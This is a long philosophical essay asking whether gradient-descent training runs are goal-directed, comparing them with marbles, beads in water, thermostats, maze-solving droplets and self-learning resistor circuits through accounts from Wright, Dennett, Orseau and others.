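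Whether this is a problem for Wright depends on what "because" means in the second condition. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that it has to refer to the past, so that a behavior occurs because earlier instances of it brought about the outcome. The copied cat's crouching has no earlier instances. Wright rejected this change, and Koons defends him by arguing that a tendency is a general fact about how the world works, and that such facts can help explain present events. But this defense doesn't clearly apply to the copied cat, since chance produced the cat and would have done so whatever crouching tends to achieve.

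Koons has further objections to relying on the past. On Millikan's theory of functions, a new invention has no function until its success leads people to make copies, and the sightless eyes of cave fish still have the function of seeing. By the same reasoning, gradient descent had no function when Cauchy first used it, even though he invented it for a purpose. An account based on present organization avoids these results, and it also covers the copied cat, which has to eat to stay alive just as the original does.

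Suppose that random faults in a computer's memory happen to produce Flint's program for finding the square root of two, and the computer runs it. The estimate approaches √2 as usual, but nobody chose the program, nobody benefits from the result, and the program does nothing to maintain itself, so it has no goal on any of the main accounts in this section. Someone who thinks that an ordinary run of the program gets its goal only from the programmer would expect this result, but it is hard to accept for someone who thinks that the ordinary run has a goal of its own, because the two computers do exactly the same thing.

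### Whether value is a natural fact

Critics may also object that science describes a world without values, so if having a goal requires that something be good, goals are not part of the natural world. Bedau replies that the account connects goals to value without saying what value is. If observers merely project value onto the world, they project goals onto it as well, but if value is objective, goals can be too. He adds that many philosophers no longer see a clear line between facts and values.

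His most convincing reply is that the account needs only the idea that some things can be better or worse off, not ethical values such as justice. A botanist can find out whether water makes a plant healthier without taking any view on right and wrong.

But measuring a plant's health doesn't explain why health is good for the plant but continuing to spin isn't good for a whirlpool. Bedau says explaining this difference would require a theory of value. If that theory says a thing's good consists in achieving its natural ends, the account is circular, because it also explains those ends by the thing's good. He answers that two concepts can be informative together even if each helps to define the other. Even if he is right, such a pair of definitions can't settle a disputed case. Someone who thinks a low loss is the training run's goal could equally call it the run's good, and could also call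 the bottom of a bowl both the goal and the good of a marble rolling in it.

The self-maintenance accounts avoid the circle by equating a system's good with whatever helps it keep maintaining itself. This step still needs a defense, but it implies that neither the marble nor an ordinary training run has a goal. Reaching the bottom of the bowl doesn't help maintain the marble, and the training run doesn't maintain itself, however low its loss gets.

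## The view that goal-directedness depends on the observer

Under several of the conditions proposed so far, whether a training run has a goal depends on where one draws its boundary. For example, the parameters have no energy supply of their own, but the computer that updates them does. One response is to look for a better condition. Minsky instead denies that facts about a system alone settle whether it has a goal. On this view, two people could agree completely about how a training run works and still disagree about whether it has a goal.

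### A frame that excludes the rock

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* defends a version of this view. It starts from four conditions for agency: an agent has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. Applying these conditions requires first deciding where the boundary lies, which variables to use in describing causes, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behavior count as adapting. The paper calls this set of decisions a reference frame.

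Under the condition about goals, one can view a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill, or even of "convincing all observers that it is a rock". A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing that. Behavior alone can't rule out such goals. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with anything a system does, because no other behavior would have received more reward. The paper concludes that we need a further principle to pick out the meaningful goals, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary.

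It is easy to construct a frame that excludes the rock. In one such frame, the boundary goes around the rock alone, so whatever moves the rock is outside it. A goal is meaningful only if assuming it improves on the predictions of mechanics, and a system adapts only if its rule for responding changes. The rock then fails three of the four conditions, and failing one would be enough to exclude it. In a more generous frame, the rock passes all four, because the boundary goes around both the rock and the Earth, any goal that fits the behavior is meaningful, and any change of direction counts as adapting.

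The strict frame also excludes plain gradient descent, whose update rule never changes, while the generous frame includes both gradient descent and the rock. A different frame could separate the two, for instance by counting only goals that a system stores as data. But choosing that frame amounts to adopting the view that goals must be represented, which still needs an argument. Making goal-directedness depend on the frame therefore doesn't settle the dispute about the rock, because people can still disagree about which frame to choose.

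The choice of frame is also probably not arbitrary. Somebody has to choose the height at which a hill counts as a mountain, but the hill's height doesn't depend on that choice, and some cutoffs are more useful than others. The paper suggests that one could select frames by how well they predict or explain. If that works, some frames are better than others, and how well a frame works depends partly on the system.

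### A utility function for any behavior

Economists and AI researchers often represent a goal by a utility function, which gives better outcomes higher numbers. Rohin Shah has argued that some utility function fits any behavior whatsoever. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be what the system does next. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would do a after h, and 0 otherwise

The system scores 1 at every step, and a system that did anything else would score less. For gradient descent on x² with a learning rate of 0.1, the utility function U is 1 when the next value is 0.8 times the present one. With a learning rate of 1.1, the estimates grow without limit, but the system still maximizes its utility function perfectly, because U is now 1 when the next value is −1.2 times the present one.

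*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* presents Shah's argument that maximizing a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed, because any behavior maximizes some utility function and not all behavior is goal-directed.

Shah's claim resembles the claim that systems with friction have Lyapunov functions, and neither kind of function is unique. But the Lyapunov claim is stronger, because a system with a strict Lyapunov function cannot cycle, whereas any behavior maximizes some utility function of Shah's kind. A thermostat that cycles, for example, has no strict Lyapunov function, but it maximizes such a utility function just as a marble does. This is possible because Shah's function compares what a system does with what it might have done instead, while a Lyapunov function compares the system's current state with its earlier ones.

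*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves a related result that includes beliefs as well as goals. It describes an agent by the world the agent believes it is in and an event the agent is trying to bring about. The paper shows that any deterministic system, meaning one whose inputs fully determine its outputs, has a description of this kind under which its behavior is the only optimal one. In one description that always works, the system believes that doing anything else would permanently end its chance of success. Random behavior can't be the only optimal behavior, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviors that would each do equally well.

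McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for recognizing agents by special features of their behavior. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), likewise questions whether behavior can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. But McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to say which descriptions are worth using. They doubt that it would often help to explain a real agent's behavior by saying that it believes it must act exactly as it does.

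### The lectern that wants to stay put

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *True Believers* (1981), illustrates the problem with a lectern. Someone who said that the lectern wants to stay where it is would predict its behavior perfectly. Dennett rejects this because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the desire to fit, so the desire gives us no new power to predict.

Dennett imagines Martians who can calculate the movements of every particle on Earth but have no concept of beliefs or desires. A person who overhears a phone call might predict that a car will soon arrive with a bottle of wine in it. The Martians could make the same prediction only through an enormous calculation, and the person's success would astonish them. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett as saying that human affairs contain patterns that persist by "absorbing physical perturbations".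 For example, if one road is closed, the driver takes another and the wine still arrives.

This view is more moderate than the claim that goals exist only in the observer's mind. Dennett once called his position instrumentalism, but according to Stich's *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, he came to regard the label as "a tactical error" because he had always been a sort of realist. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) defends a "mild realism" on which the patterns that beliefs and desires help us predict are really there. A goal is then real to the extent that assuming it improves our predictions.

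A marble's behavior also has a pattern that withstands disturbances, since the marble returns to the bottom of its bowl after a push. To see whether "it wants to be low" lets us predict anything we can't predict from mechanics, suppose the marble creeps through honey in a bowl of shape x², starting at x = 3. If we assume this desire, we can correctly predict that the marble will end at x = 0. We can predict this from mechanics too, along with how long the marble will take to get halfway.

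On some surfaces, the desire gives the wrong answer. Suppose the height of the ground is

L(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x

This surface has a deep hollow near x = −1.04 and a shallower one near x = 0.96. A marble released at x = 2 in thick honey stops in the shallower hollow, at a height of about 0.29, although the deeper one is at about −0.31. Gradient descent from x = 2 with small steps stops in the same place. Saying that the marble wants to go downhill from its current position only restates the law of motion.

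A defender might reply that attributing a desire to the marble saves work. In a large, irregular basin with only one place to rest, calculating the marble's path might take a computer, while anyone can see that it will end at the bottom. But considering the marble's energy provides the same shortcut, because friction uses up that energy until the marble rests, and it can rest in only one place.

An engineer can't work through billions of parameter changes by hand, but can still predict that a training run's loss will fall. Saying that the run wants a low loss doesn't make this prediction more precise, and it might wrongly suggest that the run would correct a learning rate that was too high. Saying that a cat is hungry is more informative, because we know of no comparably simple physical fact that predicts that the cat will leave a mousehole when someone opens a tin of tuna in the kitchen.

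### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation by comparing two explanations of the same behavior. One describes the system as a device, by listing how it responds to its inputs, and the other describes it as an agent, by stating what it tries to achieve. Newton's laws directly predict the parabolic path of a falling stone, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the shape of its path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

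Orseau and colleagues begin with even odds and update them by Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behavior) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Here M_agent is the probability of the observed behavior averaged over all the agents under consideration, and M_device is the same average for devices. The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Each agent headed for one balloon, with occasional mistakes. The devices' moves depended on the previous move and whatever was in front of the triangle.

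When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were nearly 300 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent. When the triangle made 100 random moves, the probability that it was a device was 92 percent, although neither explanation predicted the moves well.

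Gradient descent is a borderline case like the thermostat. On x² with a learning rate of 0.1, it can be described as a device that follows the rule "multiply x by 0.8" or, at slightly greater length, as an agent that follows the rule "take the step Δx that minimizes 5(Δx)² + 2xΔx". Both descriptions predict exactly the same updates. A marble in honey, observed at suitable intervals, makes the same moves, so a calculation based only on behavior must give it the same odds of being an agent.

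The odds also depend on what the observer finds simple. Orseau and colleagues consider measuring simplicity by program length. One can then turn any agent into a device by adding a fixed-length program that works out the best action for a given goal, so the evidence can never favor the agent explanation by more than a fixed amount, however long someone watches. Counting computing time as well creates the opposite problem. It penalizes devices for calculations that it doesn't count against agents, so everything might look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a larger penalty for complicated goals, which is sensible, but someone has to choose its size. They accept that the result is a subjective probability.

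### Scoring a goal against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, which compares the predictions of a goal with random guessing. Suppose that cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80 percent of the time. To find out how well a desire for cheese predicts this, we need a model of a mouse that wants cheese but sometimes makes mistakes. For each level of success, MEG uses the most random behavior that achieves it, so as to assume as little as possible. For a single decision, this gives

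p(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s])

where s is what the mouse observes, d is its choice, E[U | d, s] is the utility it can expect from that choice, and the sum runs over every available choice d′. If β is 0, the model chooses at random, and as β grows it nearly always makes the best choice. With n options, the score is

MEG = max over β of E[log p(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where the average E is over what the mouse actually does. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, the best fit is β = log 2, which makes the model choose correctly 80 percent of the time. The average log probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. So does one that always avoids it, because β can be negative.

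MEG avoids the trivial result about utility functions by considering only goals about chosen outcomes, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. If the outcomes could include the system's own actions, every deterministic system would get the maximum score. In a test on a grid where an agent had to reach a goal region, perfect behavior scored lower when the region was larger, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal.

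A marble in a bowl can score as high on this measure as the perfect mouse. If the marble starts on the left or right side, can move left or right, and is judged by whether it gets lower, it scores 0.69 because it always gets lower. MEG compares the goal only with chance, so having a simple mechanical explanation doesn't reduce the marble's score. Someone might object that the marble can only roll downhill, so it has one option (n = 1) and should score zero. But an exact gradient descent update has no alternatives either, so it would also score zero.

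In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) also argue that random wandering becomes indistinguishable from pursuing the goal if there is no cheese, or if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. These are weak objections to MEG. If the mouse's choice makes no difference to the utility, every behavior scores zero, which is the correct result because no behavior would then be evidence of a goal.

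Their objection about detail is stronger. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want cheese, this particular piece of cheese, protein, or only to stop being hungry. An experimenter could distinguish some of these goals by replacing the cheese with another source of protein, just as tilting a bowl shows that a marble goes to the lowest point and not to the painted center. But no list of experiments covers every refinement of a goal. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavior can in principle identify a goal if the observer can see everything relevant and design new environments, and if the agent acts optimally and generalizes perfectly. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models, according to the paper.

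Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the method becomes impractical when agents respond to one another. If two mice each choose a direction based on the other's choice, the causal diagram contains a loop, which MEG's diagrams don't allow. Game theory can handle some of these cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

They doubt that looking inside a system would help. In one experiment, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. But the weights determine how a network behaves, so one could often identify its task by running it on examples of both tasks. The experiment therefore shows only that these classifiers failed to extract the information from the weights.

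Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each shows only how well a model fits a system. MEG does measure this fit, but the fit depends on the system as well as the model. Once someone has fixed the options and outcomes, a mouse that wanders at random scores zero for wanting cheese, regardless of what the observer hopes to find.

### Whether goals need people

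On a simpler version of this view, a flexible and persistent system has a goal only if people take an interest in its end state. Bedau raises three objections. If the view were true, there would have been no goal-directed systems before there were people. Undiscovered forms of life would have no goals, because nobody takes an interest in them. And a marble would have a goal if someone cared whether it returned to the bottom of its bowl.

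A defender could answer the first two objections by requiring only that people would take an interest in the system if they knew about it. This reply is weak, because people might learn about a microbe and still not care what it was looking for. It also doesn't answer the third objection, since someone could bet their savings on the marble without giving it a goal.

The frame-dependent view avoids the first two objections more easily. We can say how fast a dinosaur ran relative to the ground even though nobody was there to measure it, and we can apply a frame to its hunting in the same way. The third objection doesn't apply directly, because caring about a marble isn't part of a frame. But the marble still has a goal in some frames, so anyone who finds this absurd needs a reason to reject those frames.

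The prediction view handles all three. Even if nobody ever finds an undiscovered animal, anyone who did could predict its movements better by assuming it was looking for food. Caring about a marble doesn't make its movements any easier to predict.

A difficulty for the prediction view is that predictive value depends on who is predicting. Dennett imagines Martians who can already calculate everything, so assuming that people have goals wouldn't make the Martians' predictions more accurate. Dennett answers that they would be missing a pattern that exists whether or not they notice it. One could make this more precise by fixing a standard, such as how much less calculation is needed when assuming a goal than when using the best mechanical description. The reduction would then depend on the system and the standard, not on the observer.

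Babcock's imagined law of bacteria is a harder test for this view. If biologists discovered such a law and it was simple enough, assuming that bacteria were looking for food might no longer save any calculation. If having a goal depends on what people know, the bacteria would lose their goals when the law was discovered. If it depends instead on the best mechanical description, known or unknown, they never had goals. The second answer is more plausible, but it means we can't be certain that even a cat has a goal, because there might be a simple law of cats that no one has discovered.

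## Whether a training run behaves differently from a ball with noise

The ball in honey obeys the same equation as gradient flow, but real training runs take finite, noisy steps. If those steps made a training run move in a way that no passive object can, they might distinguish it from the ball.

### A bead in water

The usual model of noisy gradient descent adds random kicks to gradient flow:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(2T) dW

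Over a short time dt, the parameters move downhill by ∇L(θ) dt and also move by a random amount. The term dW contains one random number for each parameter, with an average of 0 and a variance of dt, and T sets the strength of the noise.

Physicists use the same equation for a microscopic bead in water. *Optical Tweezers* (2020), a tutorial on trapping particles with lasers, gives the bead's velocity as the force on it times its mobility, plus a random term for jostling by water molecules. This is the equation above if L is the bead's potential energy and the unit of time makes the mobility equal to 1. T is then the water's temperature in units of energy.

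Suppose that L(x) = (x² − 1)². This function has valleys at −1 and 1, with a hump of height 1 between them. Without noise, anything that starts in the right-hand valley stays there. With noise, it eventually crosses to the other side. The physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out the average wait in 1940. For weak noise it depends on the curvature of L at the bottom of the valley, which is 8, and at the top of the hump, which is −4:

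wait ≈ (2π/√(8 × 4)) × exp(1/T) ≈ 1.11 exp(1/T)

Halving the noise from T = 0.2 to T = 0.1 makes the average wait exp(5), or about 148, times longer for both the bead and the algorithm, raising it from about 165 units of time to about 24,500. With a learning rate of 0.001, a program takes 1,000 steps per unit of time, so its average wait grows from about 165,000 steps to more than 24 million.

Kramers' formula works well for real beads. *Universality in escape from a modulated potential well* describes an experiment with a tiny bead in two overlapping laser traps, less than half a micrometer apart. The measured crossing rates agreed with the formula over four orders of magnitude.

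Noise can let a training run leave a shallow valley for a deeper one, but this doesn't make the run more purposeful, because noise has the same effect on a bead. On the uneven surface (x² − 1)² + 0.3x, a run without noise can get stuck in the shallower valley, while a noisy run with T = 0.2 spends roughly 18 times as long in the deeper valley as in the shallower one. A bead with the same noise does too, because it has less far to climb out of the shallower valley than out of the deeper one.

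### Noise with a direction

Noise from batches can be stronger in some directions than in others and can change from place to place, so Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, replace the single number T with a matrix. The overall strength of the noise is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Chaudhari and Soatto measured the noise in several small image classifiers, and the number of independent directions in which it acted was only 0.3 to 2 percent of the number of parameters.

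With such noise, a run need not spend most of its time where the loss is lowest. Chaudhari and Soatto define a potential, Φ, that is lowest where the run is most likely to be after a long time. They prove that Φ matches the loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every place. For example, take the loss ½(x² + y²), with T = 0.4 along x and T = 0.1 along y. The long-run probability of each state is proportional to

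exp(−x²/0.8 − y²/0.2)

The state (2, 0) is then exactly as likely as (0, 1), although its loss is four times as high.

If a run's goal is whatever quantity it descends, this counts against the claim that its goal is a low loss. Φ would be the better candidate, although the engineer never wrote it down. But Φ needn't fall along a single run either. The relative entropy between the present probabilities and the long-run ones does always fall, but it also does so in ordinary Markov chains.

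Chaudhari and Soatto also argue that uneven noise makes a run circulate. They show that the most likely paths are closed loops, under an assumption about how the circulating part of the motion behaves. To look for such loops, they trained a small network on shrunken images of handwritten digits for 100,000 passes through the data, and found slow, regular components in how the parameters changed. This is weaker evidence than the mathematics, because a slow drift along nearly flat directions could produce a similar pattern.

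Even if training does go round in loops, a passive bead can do the same. In *Role of inertia on the performance of Brownian gyrators*, Martins, Ben-Yedder and colleagues (2026) levitated a glass bead about 200 nanometers wide in an oval laser trap. A fluctuating electric field shook the bead along one axis as hard as a gas at 2,360 kelvin would, while the other axis stayed at room temperature. Because the oval lay at 45 degrees to the shaking, the bead circulated counterclockwise on average. *Destructive effect of fluctuations on the performance of a Brownian gyrator* (2023) analyzes an earlier experiment with a plastic bead in water, where the noise corresponded to 1,750 kelvin along one axis and 292 kelvin along the other. When friction is high, such a bead obeys the equation for descent with noise that is stronger along one axis than the other.

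Passive objects can also settle away from the lowest point. In one experiment in *Optical Tweezers*, a laser spot circled 200 times a second and nudged a bead around a ring. The bead took about 26 seconds per lap and was most likely to be found slightly past the point of lowest energy. Sand on a vibrating plate collects along the lines where the plate is still, much as a noisy training run on a flat loss would linger where the noise is weakest.

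### When the loss rises

A ball in honey never moves uphill, but a training run often does, even without batch noise. Like the run on x² with a learning rate of 1.1, gradient descent on ½Sx² overshoots the minimum by more at each step if the curvature, S, is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate. A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and researchers call the largest curvature its sharpness. From the quadratic example, one would expect a successful run to keep its sharpness below 2/η.

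Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the sharpness usually doesn't stay safely below the threshold. In one experiment they trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 small photographs, using all of them at every step. The learning rate was 0.01, so the threshold was 200. The sharpness climbed to 200, the parameters began to swing more and more widely, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. But the run didn't diverge. The loss kept falling over longer periods, with many short rises, while the sharpness hovered around the threshold. A small enough learning rate avoids this, but in one comparison training then took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

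A later paper, *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024), explains why such runs recover. When the parameters are a distance x to either side of the middle of a swing, the slope includes an extra term, ½x²∇S, where S is now the sharpness. This term has the same sign on both sides, so it doesn't cancel out, and each step moves the parameters slightly towards lower sharpness, with a larger effect when the swings are wider.

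A loss with two parameters is enough to see this. Let L(x, y) = ½yx² − y, so that y is the curvature in the x direction. With a learning rate of 0.1, the updates are

x ← (1 − 0.1y)x

y ← y + 0.1(1 − ½x²)

and the threshold for y is 20. Starting from (1, 21), the first step leads to (−1.1, 21.05), and the loss rises from −10.5 to about −8.3. The swings in x keep growing, but once x² is greater than 2, y starts to fall. When y drops below 20, the swings shrink again.

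This looks like regulation. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues lowered the learning rate partway through a run, raising the threshold from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately began to climb towards the new value. By the standard of plasticity and persistence, a sharpness of 2/η would be a goal of the run, although no engineer asked for it and no part of the program measures it. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues write that gradient descent is "trying" to increase the sharpness, but they put the word in quotation marks.

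A marble can show the same effect when it swings from side to side in a level gutter that is narrow at one end and wide at the other. If the height of the gutter's wall is ½S(y)x² at a distance x from the middle and y along its length, the force along the gutter is proportional to −½x²S′(y). This is the extra term again, and it pushes the marble towards the wide end. In both cases the swinging causes the drift, although the marble swings because of its inertia and gradient descent swings because its steps are too long.

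The rises in the loss don't remove the Lyapunov function for good, either. Cohen, Damian and colleagues average out the swings to get a smooth path, which they call the central flow:

dθ/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

Here σ² is the average squared size of the swings, which is just large enough to stop the sharpness from rising past the threshold. They prove that the loss never rises along this path. The loss of the actual run is higher by about σ²/η on average, because the run is mostly on the sides of a valley while the central flow follows the floor. They derived the path informally, but it accurately predicted the course of training for several kinds of network. So the triviality objection applies to the averaged run much as it did to the idealized one.

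### How current training methods move

These experiments used the whole data set at every step, which engineers rarely do. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) points out that when a run uses batches, it doesn't move on one fixed landscape, because each batch has its own loss surface. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found that the average curvature each step meets on its own batch's surface then settles near 2/η, while the sharpness of the full loss stays lower, especially with small batches. Andreyev and Beneventano also give a test for whether a run is swinging because of noise or because its steps are too long. When the learning rate is raised, swings due to noise widen and then settle down again, while swings due to long steps throw the run out of its valley.

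A changing landscape doesn't distinguish training from a bead's motion, since experimenters can change the bead's landscape too. In the experiment with two laser traps, they raised and lowered the hump between the traps, and the bead was most likely to cross when the hump was lowest.

Large language models also often train at the edge of stability. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models with up to 787 million parameters. At various points in training, they approximated the nearby loss with a quadratic function and corrected for directions in which the loss curves downward. They then simulated training on that function at different learning rates. In one example, the simulation was stable at the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times that rate, although the real run would not have diverged at the higher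 rate. They found this pattern in most of their runs, but it disappeared when the learning rate or the batch size was small enough.

The evidence is less clear for Muon, an optimizer increasingly common in language-model training. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that the usual edge of stability disappears under Muon. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied Muon without momentum in models with up to a billion parameters and found that a generalized measure of sharpness still levels off. The two papers measure sharpness differently, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Neither result makes Muon more like an animal, because an unusual relation between curvature and step size is still a fact about its mechanics.

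Momentum changes both where a run is stable and where it ends up. With the standard form of momentum, the sharpness threshold is (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the fraction of the previous step that carries over and η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, increasing β from 0 to 0.9 raises the threshold from 200 to 380. Friction is the corresponding variable for beads. *Direct Measurement of Kramers' Turnover with a Levitated Nanoparticle* (2017) reports that a glass bead crossed between two valleys most often at intermediate friction, which experimenters controlled by varying the air pressure around it.

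The choice of optimizer can also break up the basins of attraction. *Visualizing Basins of Attraction for Different Minimization Algorithms* (2013) compares several methods on the energy surface of a group of atoms. Some gave compact basins, while others gave basins with complicated edges or several disconnected pieces. Because a basin depends on the method as well as the surface, the loss alone doesn't determine which disturbances a run can recover from.

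Adaptive methods shrink a parameter's steps when its recent slopes have been large. Cohen, Damian and colleagues show that these methods drift towards regions of low curvature, where they can take larger steps. The optimizer's swings push it there, just as the marble's swings push it along the gutter. The drift looks more like planning, since a person might walk around a thicket to reach open ground, but the optimizer would drift in the same way if training were about to stop and the larger steps would never come. Its record of recent slopes also has a rough physical counterpart. Some pastes stiffen when stirred, so a ball sinking through one would slow down after a steep stretch.

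### Circuits that learn by settling

Physicists have built electrical networks that learn without a processor calculating their updates. *Demonstration of Decentralized, Physics-Driven Learning* (2021) describes one made of resistors that adjust themselves. When someone applies voltages to its inputs, the network settles into the state that dissipates the least power, and the voltages at its outputs are its answer.

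To learn, the network needs two identical copies. The free copy receives only the inputs. In the clamped copy, a circuit also moves the outputs towards the correct answer. Each resistor then changes its conductance, which is how easily it lets current through, at a rate proportional to

V_F² − V_C²

where V_F and V_C are the voltages across it in the free and clamped copies.

Suppose two equal resistors connect a 1-volt supply to ground, and the output is the voltage between them. The free output is 0.5 volts, and the correct answer is 0.6. The upper resistor has 0.5 volts across it in the free copy and 0.4 in the clamped copy, so its conductance rises in proportion to 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. The lower one has 0.5 and 0.6, so its conductance changes in proportion to 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11. Both changes raise the output. They stop when the free copy gives the correct answer by itself, because the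 two copies then agree.

*Machine Learning Without a Processor* (Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a network of 32 such elements built from transistors. The network learned in about five seconds to tell whether exactly one of two inputs was high, which a network of ordinary resistors can't do. It also learned to fit 29 bent lines, correcting the average first, then the slope and then the curvature. A supervisor still had to choose the examples, supply the right answers and switch the learning on and off. Imperfections in the parts kept the error from reaching zero.

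The learning doesn't depend on central timing. In *Desynchronous Learning in a Physics-Driven Learning Network* (2022), a simulated network of 143 resistors learned just as well when only a random selection of them changed at each step.

Larger networks of this kind exist only in simulation so far. In *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated one with 147 transistors that classified 69 of 71 radar signals correctly (97.2 percent). Another, with 1,247 transistors, recognized 98.06 percent of handwritten digits, compared with about 96 percent for simple linear methods. With realistic flaws and measurement noise, accuracy fell to 95.3 percent on the radar signals and 96.9 percent on the digits. The largest, with 13,664 transistors, produced grammatical sentences that weren't in its training data, from a vocabulary of 122 words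 and symbols.

Guzman, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Microscopic imprints of learned solutions in adaptive resistor networks*, describe learning in these networks as two simultaneous descents. The voltages quickly descend the power, and the conductances slowly descend the task error. The first descent also happens in a toaster, and is no reason to think a toaster has a goal. The second is closer to a training run. When the nudges to the outputs are small, it approximately follows gradient descent, though no processor calculates a gradient.

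These networks make it hard to base goal-directedness on whether a system computes a descent or undergoes one. Pandey and colleagues' program computes the kind of change that Dillavou and colleagues' circuit undergoes. If only computing counted, the program could have a goal that the circuit it imitates could not. Mayr's criterion had the same problem with a simulated marble.

The circuit still differs from a marble because it has a separate signal path, as a thermostat does. Each element compares two voltages and uses the result to charge or discharge a capacitor. Experimenters can change what the signal steers the circuit toward. In *Physical learning of power-efficient solutions* (2023), they altered how strongly the circuit amplified its measurements so that it also reduced its power use, and giving low power more weight made the errors larger. If feedback makes a system goal-directed,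 both the circuit and the computer qualify. But whether the circuit has feedback depends on its wiring, and an observer who saw only how the conductances changed couldn't distinguish those changes from passive descent on a suitably shaped surface.

### Two landscapes that agree nearby

Motion alone could still distinguish training from passive objects if a run responded to parts of the loss surface it hadn't reached. Suppose two loss surfaces are identical within some distance of the starting point, but beyond that distance one has a deep valley on the left and the other has it on the right. A bead that receives the same random kicks on both surfaces will follow the same path until it reaches the region where they differ. A training run that turned towards the deep valley before reaching that region would be doing something the bead can't.

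The experiment is unnecessary for the usual optimizers. Plain gradient descent, momentum and adaptive methods calculate each update from slopes at points the run has already visited, so they must take the same steps on both surfaces until they cross the boundary. A backtracking line search, which tests each step before taking it, can respond slightly earlier. An optimizer that tested many distant points before moving could respond much earlier, and its path would differ from a bead's in a way that noise, friction and inertia couldn't explain.

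## Whether getting around obstacles separates agents from balls

An older and simpler test of whether something responds to more than its immediate surroundings is whether it gets around obstacles. In 1890 the psychologist William James described iron filings that fly to a magnet. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card forever instead of going around its edge. Air bubbles rising through a pail of water behave similarly. Under an upturned jar full of water, they stay at the top, although sinking a short way would let them out past the rim.

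Romeo climbs a wall that separates him from Juliet, or finds another way to her, rather than keep pressing his face against it. A frog under the jar swims up, hits the glass, and explores until it gets out under the rim. James concluded that the filings follow a fixed path and that whether they reach the end depends on accident, while Romeo can change his path to reach a fixed end. James took the choice of means to future ends as the mark of a mind.

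### The detour test

To run the test, an observer chooses a measure of how far the system is from its supposed goal, then blocks its usual route, leaving open a detour that at first leads away from the goal. The system passes if it reaches the goal by the detour, and if it doesn't take the detour when the usual route is open. One success isn't enough. Samengo points out that a car that gets from one place to another once may not be steering itself, so the observer has to vary the starting point and the traffic.

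It is important to choose the measure of distance before adding the obstacle. When Romeo walks to a gate in the wall, his straight-line distance from Juliet grows, but the shortest path he can walk to her gets shorter with every step. If we switched from the first measure to the second, his walk would no longer count as a detour.

Systems can get around an obstacle in different ways. The frog tries various directions until one works, rather than heading straight for the rim of the jar. James reported that the physiologist Friedrich Goltz saw frogs escape like this even after he had removed their cerebral hemispheres. If Romeo knows where the gate is, he sets off towards it because it leads to Juliet. A current might also happen to wash a bubble past the rim, but it would have moved the bubble in the same way without the jar.

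### Droplets in mazes

Lagzi, Soh and colleagues (2010), in *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets*, found that a droplet can take the shortest path through a maze. *Physical maze solvers* (2016), a review of such experiments, describes the method. The experimenters filled a maze about 16 millimeters square with an alkaline solution, put a block of gel soaked in hydrochloric acid at the exit, waited about 40 seconds for the acid to spread, and placed a droplet at the entrance. A weak acid in the droplet changed the surrounding surface tension by an amount that depended on the local acidity, and the uneven tension produced a flow that carried the droplet towards the gel. According to Neatorama's *humans and rats can traverse a maze* (2010), the trip took about a minute, and one droplet went astray twice before getting back on course.

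The acid spreads along the channels and not through the walls, so its concentration falls with distance from the exit along the channels. By following the acid, the droplet gets closer to the exit along the channels. Where a channel bends back, this takes the droplet farther from the exit in a straight line, which is why it seems to pass the test.

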